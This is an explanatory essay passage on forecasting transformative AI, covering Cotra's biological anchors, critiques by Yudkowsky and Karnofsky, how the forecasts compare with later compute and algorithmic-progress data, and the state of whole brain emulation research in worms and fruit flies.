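Cotra kept 10⁴¹ as the median for this anchor, even though she could see ways to do better than evolution. Animal populations were as large as their habitats could support, which was larger than a search for intelligence required. Survival was also a noisy test of ability, because a clever animal could die in a flood. But she might also have left something out, such as the chemistry of early animals that had hardly any neurons. She let the possible errors offset one another, which was simple but hard to justify. The figure also assumes that researchers already have suitable environments for the model to learn in. Evolution took place in an environment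 that already existed, while a programmer might need a lot of computation to simulate one.

The next table compares the product of the central figures for each anchor with the median Cotra reported. The two differ partly because she combined ranges of values, not just the central ones.

| Anchor | Product of central figures | Reported median | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁴ | 10²⁸ | 5% |
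| Neural network, short horizon | 2 × 10³² | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 4 × 10³⁴ | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 2 × 10³⁵ | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 2 × 10³⁸ | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor predicts | – | – | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's judgements. She gave the lifetime anchor little weight because machines had consistently needed more examples than people. She thought there was a 90% chance that an amount of computation within or below the evolution anchor's range would be enough. One reason was that AlphaStar's entire training used about as much computation as a hundredth of a second of evolution. If researchers were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons.

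### From FLOP to a year

About 35% of the weight is on anchors that require less computation than the medium horizon, and 35% is on possibilities that require more, so the overall median is near the medium horizon's median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so that much computation would have cost $300 quadrillion, thousands of times the world's annual output.

Cotra expected the price to become affordable as spending grew and hardware and algorithms improved. Epoch AI summarised her main assumptions in 2022. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, until it reached 1% of the largest country's GDP. The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor.

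The table below applies these rates to a budget of $1 billion in 2025, with American GDP growing 3% a year and better algorithms halving the required compute every three years. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since 2020.

| Year | Largest budget | FLOP per dollar | Training compute | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ |
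| 2035 | $32 billion | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10³⁰ |
| 2045 | $440 billion | 10²⁰ | 5 × 10³¹ | 10³⁴ |
| 2055 | $590 billion | 2 × 10²¹ | 10³³ | 3 × 10³⁶ |

Effective compute passes 3 × 10³⁴ in about 2046. If algorithms could improve only 100-fold in total, it would pass that level in about 2051. Cotra's fuller calculation gave a 10% chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and a 78% chance by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050.

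Because the three trends multiply, effective compute grows tenfold about every three years until spending reaches its limit. This makes the date much less uncertain than the amount of computation, as in Moravec's forecast. Alexander changed the weights, cut the spending limit to 0.1% of GDP, slowed the growth in hardware and the economy, and sped up progress in algorithms, but the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065.

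But Alexander's changes partly cancelled out, and changes that don't offset each other shift the forecast more. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists Cotra's own estimates of the chance of transformative AI by 2036, which are 2% in her conservative version, 18% in her best guess and 45% in her aggressive version. The median date in the conservative version is 2090. By February 2026 Alexander had concluded in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that a date in the 2050s no longer seemed plausible.

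### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky argued in a 2021 essay that changing the biological quantity can't fix this kind of forecast. Moravec used the computation of one brain. Around 2006, someone on the internet used the computation of evolution, which Yudkowsky recalls as about 10⁴³ operations, though he isn't certain. Cotra used the computation needed to train brain-sized networks. Yudkowsky thinks they all made the same mistake, even though each believed they had corrected the previous forecaster's.

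He first claims that brains and machines use computation in very different ways. Evolution tried out small changes to living animals, while engineers think about a problem, write programs and train them. We can therefore infer very little about how much computation engineers will need from how much evolution used, just as we can't work out how much petrol a car needs from how much food a horse eats.

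He then argues that the date of AGI depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first, but they need to know all three to predict the date. For example, at Cotra's rates of growth in spending and hardware, a discovery that cut the computing power needed for training by a factor of 10,000 would bring the date forward by about 15 years.

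Cotra's forecast includes progress in algorithms. She started from a study that found the computation needed for a fixed level of image recognition had fallen 44-fold in seven years, and she assumed slower progress for transformative AI. Yudkowsky replies that a steady rate can't capture new ideas. Halving the computation every two to three years reduces it about 50-fold in 15 years. This seems to imply that researchers in 2006 could have matched the AI of 2021 with 50 times the computation it used, which he finds absurd.

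This is a good criticism of using one rate for everything. The image-recognition study measured how much less computation was needed to do something researchers could already do, so it could not measure the value of a method that made a new task possible. Steady progress can still be useful for forecasting, though, since many small improvements may add up to a fairly regular trend.

Yudkowsky also thinks these estimates are more likely to be too high than too low because they are based on current methods. He argues that people find more efficient methods over time and seldom forget them, so in 30 years they will usually be using something more efficient than the best method known today.

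Yudkowsky's best-known argument is about electricity. If matching the brain's use of a resource were a good way to date AGI, we could have predicted that AGI would arrive in the year when engineers could supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts. We can see why that is ridiculous because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. He thinks comparing their FLOP would seem just as ridiculous if we understood how they use computation.

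The electricity argument does show why a forecaster needs a reason to think that the chosen resource limits performance. Cotra had one for computation, because larger training runs had produced better models fairly regularly, whereas giving an old computer more watts doesn't make it more capable. Computation is therefore a much better choice than electricity. But the trend doesn't show at what point transformative AI will appear, so it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's question about how much computation a machine needs.

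He also mentions a joke, attributed to Charles Platt, that forecasters always expect strong AI in 30 years. Cotra's median in 2020 was 2050, exactly 30 years away. The match is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show which step of the calculation is wrong.

### A date or a limit?

Holden Karnofsky, one of the leaders of Open Philanthropy, replied that most of Yudkowsky's criticism applied to assumptions Cotra had not made. Cotra asked when people could afford to build transformative AI by training one enormous network with the methods of 2020, but she did not claim that they would build it that way. If that approach would work, and somebody finds a cheaper one first, transformative AI arrives sooner. Karnofsky therefore thought the method was better for setting a latest date than for predicting the actual one.

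This reading treats the brain's computation as an upper limit, so it can hold even if brains and machines use computation as differently as Yudkowsky says. Someone who knows that a sledgehammer will open a box can say it won't take more than a sledgehammer, without knowing what the lock is like. Unforeseen discoveries are not an objection either, because they would bring the date forward without changing the limit.

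Yudkowsky had anticipated this reply in his essay. The compute-heavy method sets a limit only if it works, and he called that assumption "not only tentative but probably false". He suspected that a brain-sized version of GPT-3's design, trained with the methods of the time, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, perhaps at the level he expected of GPT-4. Karnofsky thought a design fairly close to GPT-3's, though not necessarily identical, was a strong contender, given enough computation and decades to improve it.

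This was their main disagreement, and biology couldn't settle it. The brain proves that a system with its resources can be intelligent, but not that a particular kind of neural network would become intelligent if it were large enough. Only training larger networks could provide that evidence. Models have since gone well beyond the first GPT-4, which supports Karnofsky's view, although their developers have also added new training methods.

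Karnofsky also reads Cotra's results more cautiously than she did. She agreed that a cheaper route might come first, which would make her dates too late. But she also thought that data, testing or regulation could cause delays even after the computation became affordable, which would make them too early. She therefore treated 2050 as a rough central estimate. Karnofsky's own median was later, at around 2060, because he thought such a dramatic claim should meet a high burden of proof. That median falls after the supposed limit, so he was treating the limit as very soft.

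### Was evolution lucky?

The evolution anchor seems the safest limit because evolution did produce human intelligence. It assumes that engineers would succeed too if they could repeat everything evolution did. In 2012 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that arguments of this kind face a problem called an observation selection effect. Only intelligent beings can ask how intelligence evolved, so they will always find that it evolved on their planet, however unlikely that was.

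Suppose there are a trillion planets with simple animals. Intelligence might evolve on one in a thousand of them, producing a billion civilisations, or on one in a billion, producing a thousand. In both cases, every civilisation will find that evolution produced intelligence on its own planet, so we can't easily infer from our own history which case we are in. The difference matters for the anchor because, if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a million, engineers who imitated evolution would need about a million attempts on average, which would raise the anchor from 10⁴¹ FLOP to 10⁴⁷.

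Philosophers disagree about how much we can learn from our own existence. Some think we should reason as if we were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist. What we see is then equally likely in both cases, so it doesn't help us choose between them. Others think our existence is evidence for theories on which more observers exist. On that view we should shift the odds by a factor of a million towards the case with a billion civilisations, and the problem largely disappears. Critics object that this lets people become almost certain that the universe is crowded without looking at it.

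Shulman and Bostrom looked for evidence that would count under either view. We could only be here to ask the question if our own ancestors became intelligent, but our existence didn't require octopuses to become clever. Octopuses can solve problems, although their last common ancestor with us lived more than 500 million years ago and had a very simple nervous system. Crows, elephants and dolphins also developed impressive abilities separately from our line. This suggests that evolution doesn't need extraordinary luck to get from simple nervous systems to fairly clever animals.

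None of those animals developed science or written language, so the last step, from ape to human, could still have been very improbable. How quickly it happened is some evidence against this. Suppose the step was so improbable that on most planets it would not happen within a billion years. On the few planets where it did, it would be about equally likely to happen at any time in that period, so the chance of it happening in the first six million years, roughly the time our ancestors took, would be only about 0.6%.

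Cotra's anchor also avoids some of the steps where luck might have mattered most, because it begins with the first neurons. If the origin of life or of complex cells was a fluke, the estimate isn't affected, as long as engineers can start from something like a simple nervous system. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the selection effect weakens the argument from evolution moderately or not at all, depending on which view of observers is right. But even if evolution wasn't lucky, 10⁴¹ FLOP is 10 trillion times the 10²⁸ that Cotra got from a single lifetime, so knowing that 10⁴¹ would be enough still leaves an enormous range for how much is needed.

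## How the brain-based forecasts turned out

A brain-based forecast predicts how fast some input, such as computing power, will grow and when AGI will follow. A forecaster can be right about the first and wrong about the second, so it makes sense to score them separately. Only Moravec's date for AGI has passed, and AGI doesn't exist yet, so we can score the later forecasts only on their input predictions.

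### Moravec's computer and Kurzweil's

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky calls Moravec's hardware forecast almost perfect, saying that the 10¹³ operations per second Moravec predicted for 2010 arrived in 2008. If anything, Moravec was too cautious, since Japan's Earth Simulator passed 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s in 2002. By 2008 a supercomputer had reached 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which Carlsmith later thought was probably enough to match the brain.

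Human-level AI did not arrive in 2010. A higher estimate of the brain's computation would not have made the forecast correct, because supercomputers passed 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range, in 2018, and human-level AI did not arrive then either.

We can see part of what was missing by asking what Moravec's computer could have trained. AlexNet, the network that persuaded most vision researchers to switch to deep learning in 2012, took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. At 10¹³ FLOP/s that is about 14 hours' work, so fast enough hardware existed a decade before anyone built AlexNet. Researchers lacked the methods, and the million labelled photographs it learned from. GPT-3, from 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. For that, Moravec's computer would have needed

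3 × 10²³ ÷ 10¹³ = 3 × 10¹⁰ seconds,

or about 1,000 years. It could have run GPT-3 at a reasonable speed if somebody else had trained it first.

Kurzweil's hardware forecast was worse, but his date may turn out to be better. He expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2023. A top graphics card that year cost about $1,600, or roughly $1,000 in 2001 dollars. It performed about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s at ordinary precision and 3 × 10¹⁴ at a lower precision common in AI, so it was 60 to 240 times too slow. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, AI chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, Kurzweil's computer will arrive 10 to 14 years late. But the card was only 3 to 12 times slower than Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain, so Kurzweil missed mostly because his own estimate for the brain was high.

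Kurzweil also predicted in 1999 that machines would reach human-level intelligence by 2029. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that by then a computer would pass as a person in long typed conversations with judges. The deadline has not passed, and some forecasters now expect very powerful AI even sooner. Even if Kurzweil is right about the date, the cheap hardware his argument relied on will not have arrived by then.

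### What Cotra and Davidson expected

Cotra's 2020 forecast had a median in the early 2050s. She moved it to 2040 in 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT, and said the change came more from further thought and discussion than from events. In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, extended her model to include AI that speeds up AI research, and got a median of 2043.

In 2025 John Crox graded Davidson's model against data and projections from Epoch AI. Most of the grades apply to Cotra's model too, and Alexander reports them in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*:

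| Growth per year | Expected | Epoch AI's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Gain from better algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

(The 2.8 comes from dividing the expected growth in effective compute by the expected gain from algorithms.)

Cotra and Davidson were close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computation would get cheaper, but they ignored the possibility of longer training runs. Their largest error was in algorithms, where the yearly growth factor was 3.0 instead of the 1.3 they expected, about 2.3 times as high. For training compute, the factor was 3.6 instead of 2.8, about 1.3 times as high. Multiplied together, these errors made overall yearly growth about three times what they expected. By November 2026, Epoch AI put the growth in training compute since 2020 higher, at fivefold a year.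 That would raise the error for training compute from 1.3 to 1.8 times, still less than the error for algorithms.

Cotra's forecast of training compute looks better still if we check it in a single year. The $1 billion run she expected by 2025 would have used 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest known run of 2025, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ according to Epoch AI. But if algorithms had improved threefold a year since 2020, that was worth

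5 × 10²⁶ × 3⁵ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

with 2020 methods, about 100 times the effective compute Cotra expected. On her schedule, companies would have reached that level around 2030.

### How she came to underestimate algorithms

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model. In the image-recognition study she started from, the computation needed to match AlexNet had halved about every 16 months. The time software needed to solve a standard set of optimisation problems had halved about every 13 months. She knew of only one other systematic study, which Christiano thought was consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

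She expected slower progress than the image study found, for two reasons. Researchers could work directly on improving results on a narrow benchmark, but nobody could yet measure progress on a transformative model. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. These were sensible reasons, though she said other people might expect faster progress than the study found.

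Later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2019, so researchers had already found most of the savings there and had much more room to improve at the frontier. A 2026 essay, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, compares three estimates for language models. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain per year. Gundlach and colleagues estimated about threefold per year, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, about fourfold. The agreement is encouraging, although Amodei called his figure a guess.

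### How far each error moves the date

We can compare the damage done by different errors with a simple formula:

years = orders of magnitude to cross ÷ log₁₀(growth per year).

In Alexander's description, the forecast requires an increase of about twelve orders of magnitude (factors of ten), roughly the gap between GPT-3 and 10³⁵ FLOP. Starting from 2020, this takes 12 ÷ log₁₀ 3.6 ≈ 21.6 years at the expected rate, ending in about 2041. At the rate from Epoch AI's data, it takes 12 ÷ log₁₀ 10.7 ≈ 11.7 years, ending in about 2031.

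If the growth rate is right but the brain's computation is uncertain by four orders of magnitude, as in Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the forecast date moves by 7.2 years at the slower rate and 3.9 years at the faster one. The mistaken growth rate therefore caused a larger error than the whole of that range could have.

Most of the error in Cotra's algorithmic rate came from her main source, the image study, and less came from her decision to slow the study's rate down. If she had used that rate unchanged, effective compute would have grown about 4.7-fold a year, and crossing twelve orders of magnitude would still have taken 18 years.

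The calculation assumes constant growth, whereas Cotra expected growth to slow once spending reached a limit, which is one reason her median was later than 2041. It also treats a tenfold gain from algorithms as equivalent to ten times as much computation. And it assumes the distance of twelve orders of magnitude, which the anchors were supposed to establish. The anchors range from 10²⁴ FLOP for an unadjusted lifetime to 10⁴¹ for evolution, and crossing those 17 orders would take 31 years at the slower rate or 17 at the faster one. So a badly chosen anchor could still cause a larger error than a wrong growth rate.

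The next table shows when effective compute would reach Cotra's median for each anchor. The third column uses her rates, with better algorithms halving the compute needed every three years. The last column starts from Grok 4's 1.2 × 10²⁹ effective FLOP in mid-2025 and multiplies it by 10.7 each year.

| Anchor | Median FLOP | At Cotra's rates | At 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 2027 | 2024 |
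| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 2035 | 2027 |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 2042 | 2029 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2046 | 2030 |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 2061 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2074 | 2037 |

The later dates in the last column are not realistic, because a single training run would eventually cost trillions of dollars. But the medium-horizon row agrees with Crox's estimate of 2030, which came from putting Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model. Cotra had given only a 10% chance of transformative AI being affordable by 2031.

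Two critics had seen this weakness. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the complicated forecast depended on one or two rough guesses, but focused mainly on the falling price of computation and mentioned algorithms only briefly. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, writing with two more years of data, expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra had assumed. He also thought her model was overconfident because it used single values for the rates of progress instead of ranges.

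### What the training runs produced

Training runs passed 10²⁴ FLOP, the computation of one human upbringing at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, around the beginning of 2022. Google's PaLM, which appeared that April, had 540 billion parameters and trained on 780 billion tokens. By the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, that is

6 × 5.4 × 10¹¹ × 7.8 × 10¹¹ ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimates was trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. As of July 2026, the largest training run Epoch knew of was still Grok 4's, though companies often keep their training compute secret.

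| Model | Training FLOP | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ | Write fluent paragraphs, but fail at long sums |
| PaLM (2022) | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | Solve 58% of a set of school maths word problems |
| GPT-4 (2023) | About 2 × 10²⁵ | Pass a simulated bar exam |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | Solve about two-thirds of the ARC-AGI-1 grid puzzles |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (2026) | Not published | Set a record on an index of many benchmarks |

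PaLM wasn't an AGI, so a lifetime's worth of computation was not enough with the methods of 2022. But a child learns from far fewer words than PaLM did, and a machine that learned as efficiently might need no more computation than a child does.

The index in the last row is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 scored 174, 20 points above Gemini 3 Pro, a leading model from a year earlier. Before companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the best score rose by 6 points a year. It has risen by 14 points a year since.

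Recent progress has depended less on the size of the largest training run. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, December 2026) reports a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, often much less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that this includes the later stages of training. Because the statement covers only most of the models, the largest may have used more. Even so, a model that advanced the frontier in 2026 must have been better than Grok 4, and at least some of these models used less than a fifth of Grok 4's training computation. This is only a rough check on the rate of algorithmic progress, since xAI may have used its computation unusually inefficiently, but it is consistent with a gain of threefold a year or more.

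Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks algorithmic progress has made total training compute a poor guide to a model's ability. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in one run, though it would still need enormous amounts of computation for experiments and generating training data. Cotra's anchors estimate the compute needed for one successful training run, so they leave out much of what companies now use their chips for.

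Progress in reinforcement learning is also hard to express as effective compute. Pretraining loss measures how well a model has learned to predict text before reinforcement learning begins, and a lower loss is better (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). OpenAI's o3 had a higher loss than its GPT-4.5 (0.902 compared with 0.876). But after further training, o3 was the more capable model, scoring 149 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index compared with 137 for GPT-4.5, according to 机器之心.

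### Forecasts from measured progress

Most current forecasters measure how quickly AI is improving and extend the trend, so they no longer need brain-based estimates. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. It relies on time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured in hours of a skilled person's work.

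In April, Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. He now thought time horizons were doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5, and he lowered the horizon required, at 80% reliability, from three years to one. The second change was a judgement based on how impressive a new model seemed. At one doubling every four months, it saves

4 × log₂ 3 ≈ 6 months.

Forecasters who use this method therefore still have to guess how much is enough, as Cotra did when she chose an anchor. Their guess matters less than hers because the trend is fast and the models are closer to the goal.

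In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead called this a huge weakness in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), because it was unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponded to their milestone. They added forecasts based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers. But their model still calculates when effective compute will reach a required level, as Cotra's forecast did, with a measured quantity in place of the biological one.

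The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts sharply in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their simple extrapolations put the first of these milestones between mid-2027 and mid-2028, and most don't include any further speedup from AI doing research.

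The largest reason for the change was a METR estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. If the effects of the causes multiply, AI accounts for a factor of 2⁰·⁸ ≈ 1.7. An effect that large by November had less than a 4% chance in even the most aggressive version of the group's own model.

That evidence is hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it could plausibly be read in several ways. METR would not have been surprised by any speedup between 1.3-fold and threefold.

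Some people who rely on recent progress expect slower change. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, up from about 15%.

### Were the anchors informative or lucky?

Alexander leaves this question open. In the anchors' favour, he argues that Cotra was right to treat progress as smooth and measurable, and that the paradigm shift Yudkowsky expected had not happened by February 2026. But Yudkowsky was right about the direction of the error. He had reasoned that AGI would come before 2050, either because existing methods worked sooner than Cotra thought or because people found better ones. He had also warned that forecasters could graph computing power but not knowledge. The largest error was in how fast knowledge grew.

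Alexander also thinks the measured time horizons rule out the short-horizon anchor, since models can already do most tasks that take people seconds without being AGI. That conclusion seems premature. Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience in each training example, not the length of task a trained model can do. Effective compute also hasn't reached that anchor's median of 10³¹ FLOP, so the anchor hasn't been tested yet.

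The medium-horizon anchor agrees with forecasts of around 2030, but a much simpler estimate gives nearly the same date. Someone who knew only that the compute needed lay between that of one lifetime (10²⁴ FLOP) and all of evolution (10⁴¹) could have picked the middle on a log scale, about 3 × 10³². At the faster growth rate, effective compute would reach that level in late 2028, about two years before it reached the medium-horizon anchor. Biology therefore mainly supplied the two ends of the range, and the work on horizon lengths and genomes made little difference to the date.

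The anchors are also flexible enough to fit quite different outcomes. If AGI arrived in 2027, its effective compute could be close to the short-horizon median of 10³¹ FLOP, while its actual training run might use only about 10²⁷ FLOP, which is the lifetime anchor after Cotra multiplied it by 1,000. A supporter could then say that either anchor was right. If AGI arrived in 2040, slower growth could have kept effective compute within the evolution anchor's range until then. The anchors would clearly fail if effective compute went well beyond 10⁴¹ FLOP without producing AGI, but reaching that level would take more than ten years even at the present rate of growth.

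## Copying the whole brain: emulation and its forecasts

Cotra's anchors use the brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AGI. Whole brain emulation would skip the training by copying a working brain. Nobody would have to understand how the brain works, as long as the copy included every detail that affects how it works.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) distinguish emulation from simulation in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. A simulation only has to give the same outputs as the original, while an emulation also has to produce them through the same internal causes, down to some chosen level of detail. In their example, a language model trained on a person's diary could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it had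 none.

They took this distinction from the first detailed plan for emulation, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that copying the brain's parts at some intermediate level of detail would be enough to produce thought and memory without anybody programming them. Nobody yet knows what that level is, and the computing power an emulation needs depends enormously on it.

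### From tissue to a running model

Researchers first record the activity of a living brain. They then preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes in a step called proofreading. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections.

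The images take up a great deal of storage. A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres. At one measurement every 10 nanometres and two bytes per measurement, it fills

500 × (10⁵)³ × 2 = 10¹⁸ bytes,

or a million terabytes. A human brain would fill more than 2,000 times as much.

The next step is to work out how each cell and synapse behaves. An electron microscope shows where a synapse is and how large it is, but very little about its molecules, which determine how strongly and how fast the receiving cell responds. Modellers have to get values for these responses from recordings, borrow them from similar cells, or adjust them until the model's activity looks right. They can then test the model by comparing its activity with recordings they didn't use to build it, switching off the same neurons in the model and the animal, or giving the model a simulated body and watching what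 it does.

Finding the right numbers is now the step that most limits progress. Schons points out in *Building Brains on a Computer* that a 1980s computer chip could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, several times as many as a roundworm has. Researchers instead lack data from living brains, and no one has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The table shows the state of the field in late 2025.

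| Animal | Neurons | Connections mapped | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | All, in several worms | About half |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, proofreading unfinished | About 80% |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | All | Much of the brain, but not cell by cell |
| Mouse | 70 million | About 0.2% of the brain | About a million |
| Human | 86 billion | About a millionth of the brain | Hundreds |

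For large brains, proofreading has also been too expensive. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that it would cost $7 to $21 billion for a mouse, or $100 to $300 per neuron. Schons thinks three newer techniques could bring the whole map down to about $100 million, or $1.40 per neuron: swelling the tissue until an ordinary light microscope can resolve it, labeling each neuron with its own combination of proteins, and using better tracing software. Nobody has yet tried this on an entire mouse brain. Even if mapping becomes that cheap, recording won't keep up, because researchers can image dead tissue for years but must record activity in a living brain, which scatters light.

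### What the worm's map leaves out

In 1986 John White and colleagues published a map of the nervous system of *C. elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long. The map took them about 15 years to make and showed roughly 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, gives the obvious objection that if there is still no convincing digital worm after all this time, there is little reason to expect an emulation of anything bigger.

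One reason is that the map shows which cells are connected, but not what the connections do. Researchers have electrical measurements for only a few of the worm's cells, so modellers use values from other species for the rest. Gap junctions are also easy to miss in the images. The 1986 map combined data from several worms, and later work found that as many as 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between worms.

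Many of the worm's signals don't use the mapped connections. Its neurons release more than 300 kinds of neuropeptide, small protein-like molecules that drift to cells elsewhere, and biologists have matched 461 pairs of peptide and receptor. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues switched on individual neurons with light and recorded how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often didn't travel as expected from the anatomy, partly because of these molecules. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no simulation of the worm included neuropeptides as of 2025.

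The worm is also hard to record. Schons explains that as it crawls, its head swings nearly twice its own width every second, and its body twists into shapes that tracking software can't follow.

The existing models reflect these gaps. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, produced a worm that crawls, but as its developers described it in 2018, signals passed only from the neurons to the body. BAAIWorm, from 2024, has feedback from the body and zigzags towards food, but includes only 136 of the worm's 302 neurons. Its builders checked five of these neurons against electrical recordings, then adjusted the connections until the network's activity resembled that of real worms. Another group ignored the wiring and trained artificial networks on recordings of neural activity from 284 worms. These networks could predict activity for up to about 20 seconds. If the trend in the group's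 results holds, predicting about two minutes would require recordings from some 8,400 worms.

The worm shows that emulating a brain takes more than a complete map, but it's a poor guide to how hard other animals will be. Most of its neurons send graded signals instead of spikes, and it relies unusually heavily on drifting molecules to carry signals. The effort has also been small. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

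### What the fly's map can predict

In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Proofreading it took 33 person-years. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the publication of the largest brain map so far. It covers a male fly's brain and its nerve cord, which does roughly the job of our spinal cord.

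Philip Shiu and colleagues built a working model from the FlyWire map with few assumptions. Each model neuron is a simple unit that sends a spike when its input reaches a threshold. The number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of their connection, and the predicted transmitter determines whether it excites or inhibits. The researchers fitted only one number, the effect of a single synapse, and used the same value for the whole brain. They chose it so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second drove a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts to about 80% of its maximum firing rate.

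They then used the model to predict which neurons take part in feeding and in cleaning the antennae. They tested these predictions by comparing the model's activity with recordings from real flies, and by silencing or activating the same neurons in both. The model was right in 91% of 164 tests. It also correctly predicted that a little-understood group of taste neurons would suppress feeding.

This is good evidence that wiring contains a lot of information about function, at least for simple responses to taste and touch. But the model's neurons are silent until something stimulates them, and the model leaves out gap junctions, hunger and learning.

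Janne Lappalainen and colleagues modelled about 45,000 neurons in the part of the fly's brain that detects visual motion. They kept the wiring fixed and trained the unknown properties of each cell type, such as how fast it responds, until the network could detect movement in film clips. Although they didn't train it on recordings of neurons, many of its cells behaved like the real ones, for example by responding more strongly to light or dark edges, or to movement in a particular direction. When the researchers altered the wiring or swapped excitation and inhibition, the cells no longer matched the real ones.

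Knowing a circuit's purpose can therefore make up for some missing measurements. But emulation was supposed to work without that kind of understanding, and nobody could write down a similar training task for most of the human brain.

### The embodied fly of 2026

In March 2026 a start-up, Eon Systems, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and eats. The company claimed it had connected a complete emulated brain to a body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*.

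The company's own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (Eon Systems, 2026), is more modest. The team, which included Shiu, joined his brain model to Lappalainen's visual model and an existing simulated body. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes signals between brain and body. More than 1,000 neurons carry commands out of a fly's brain, and the team used only a handful of them as controls, including two for steering and one for forward speed. Separate software, trained to imitate real flies, turned these commands into leg movements. The team chose by hand how strongly each neuron affected the body. They call the visual signals "decorative" because these hardly influence what the fly does. They also warn against treating the result as proof that structure alone is enough.

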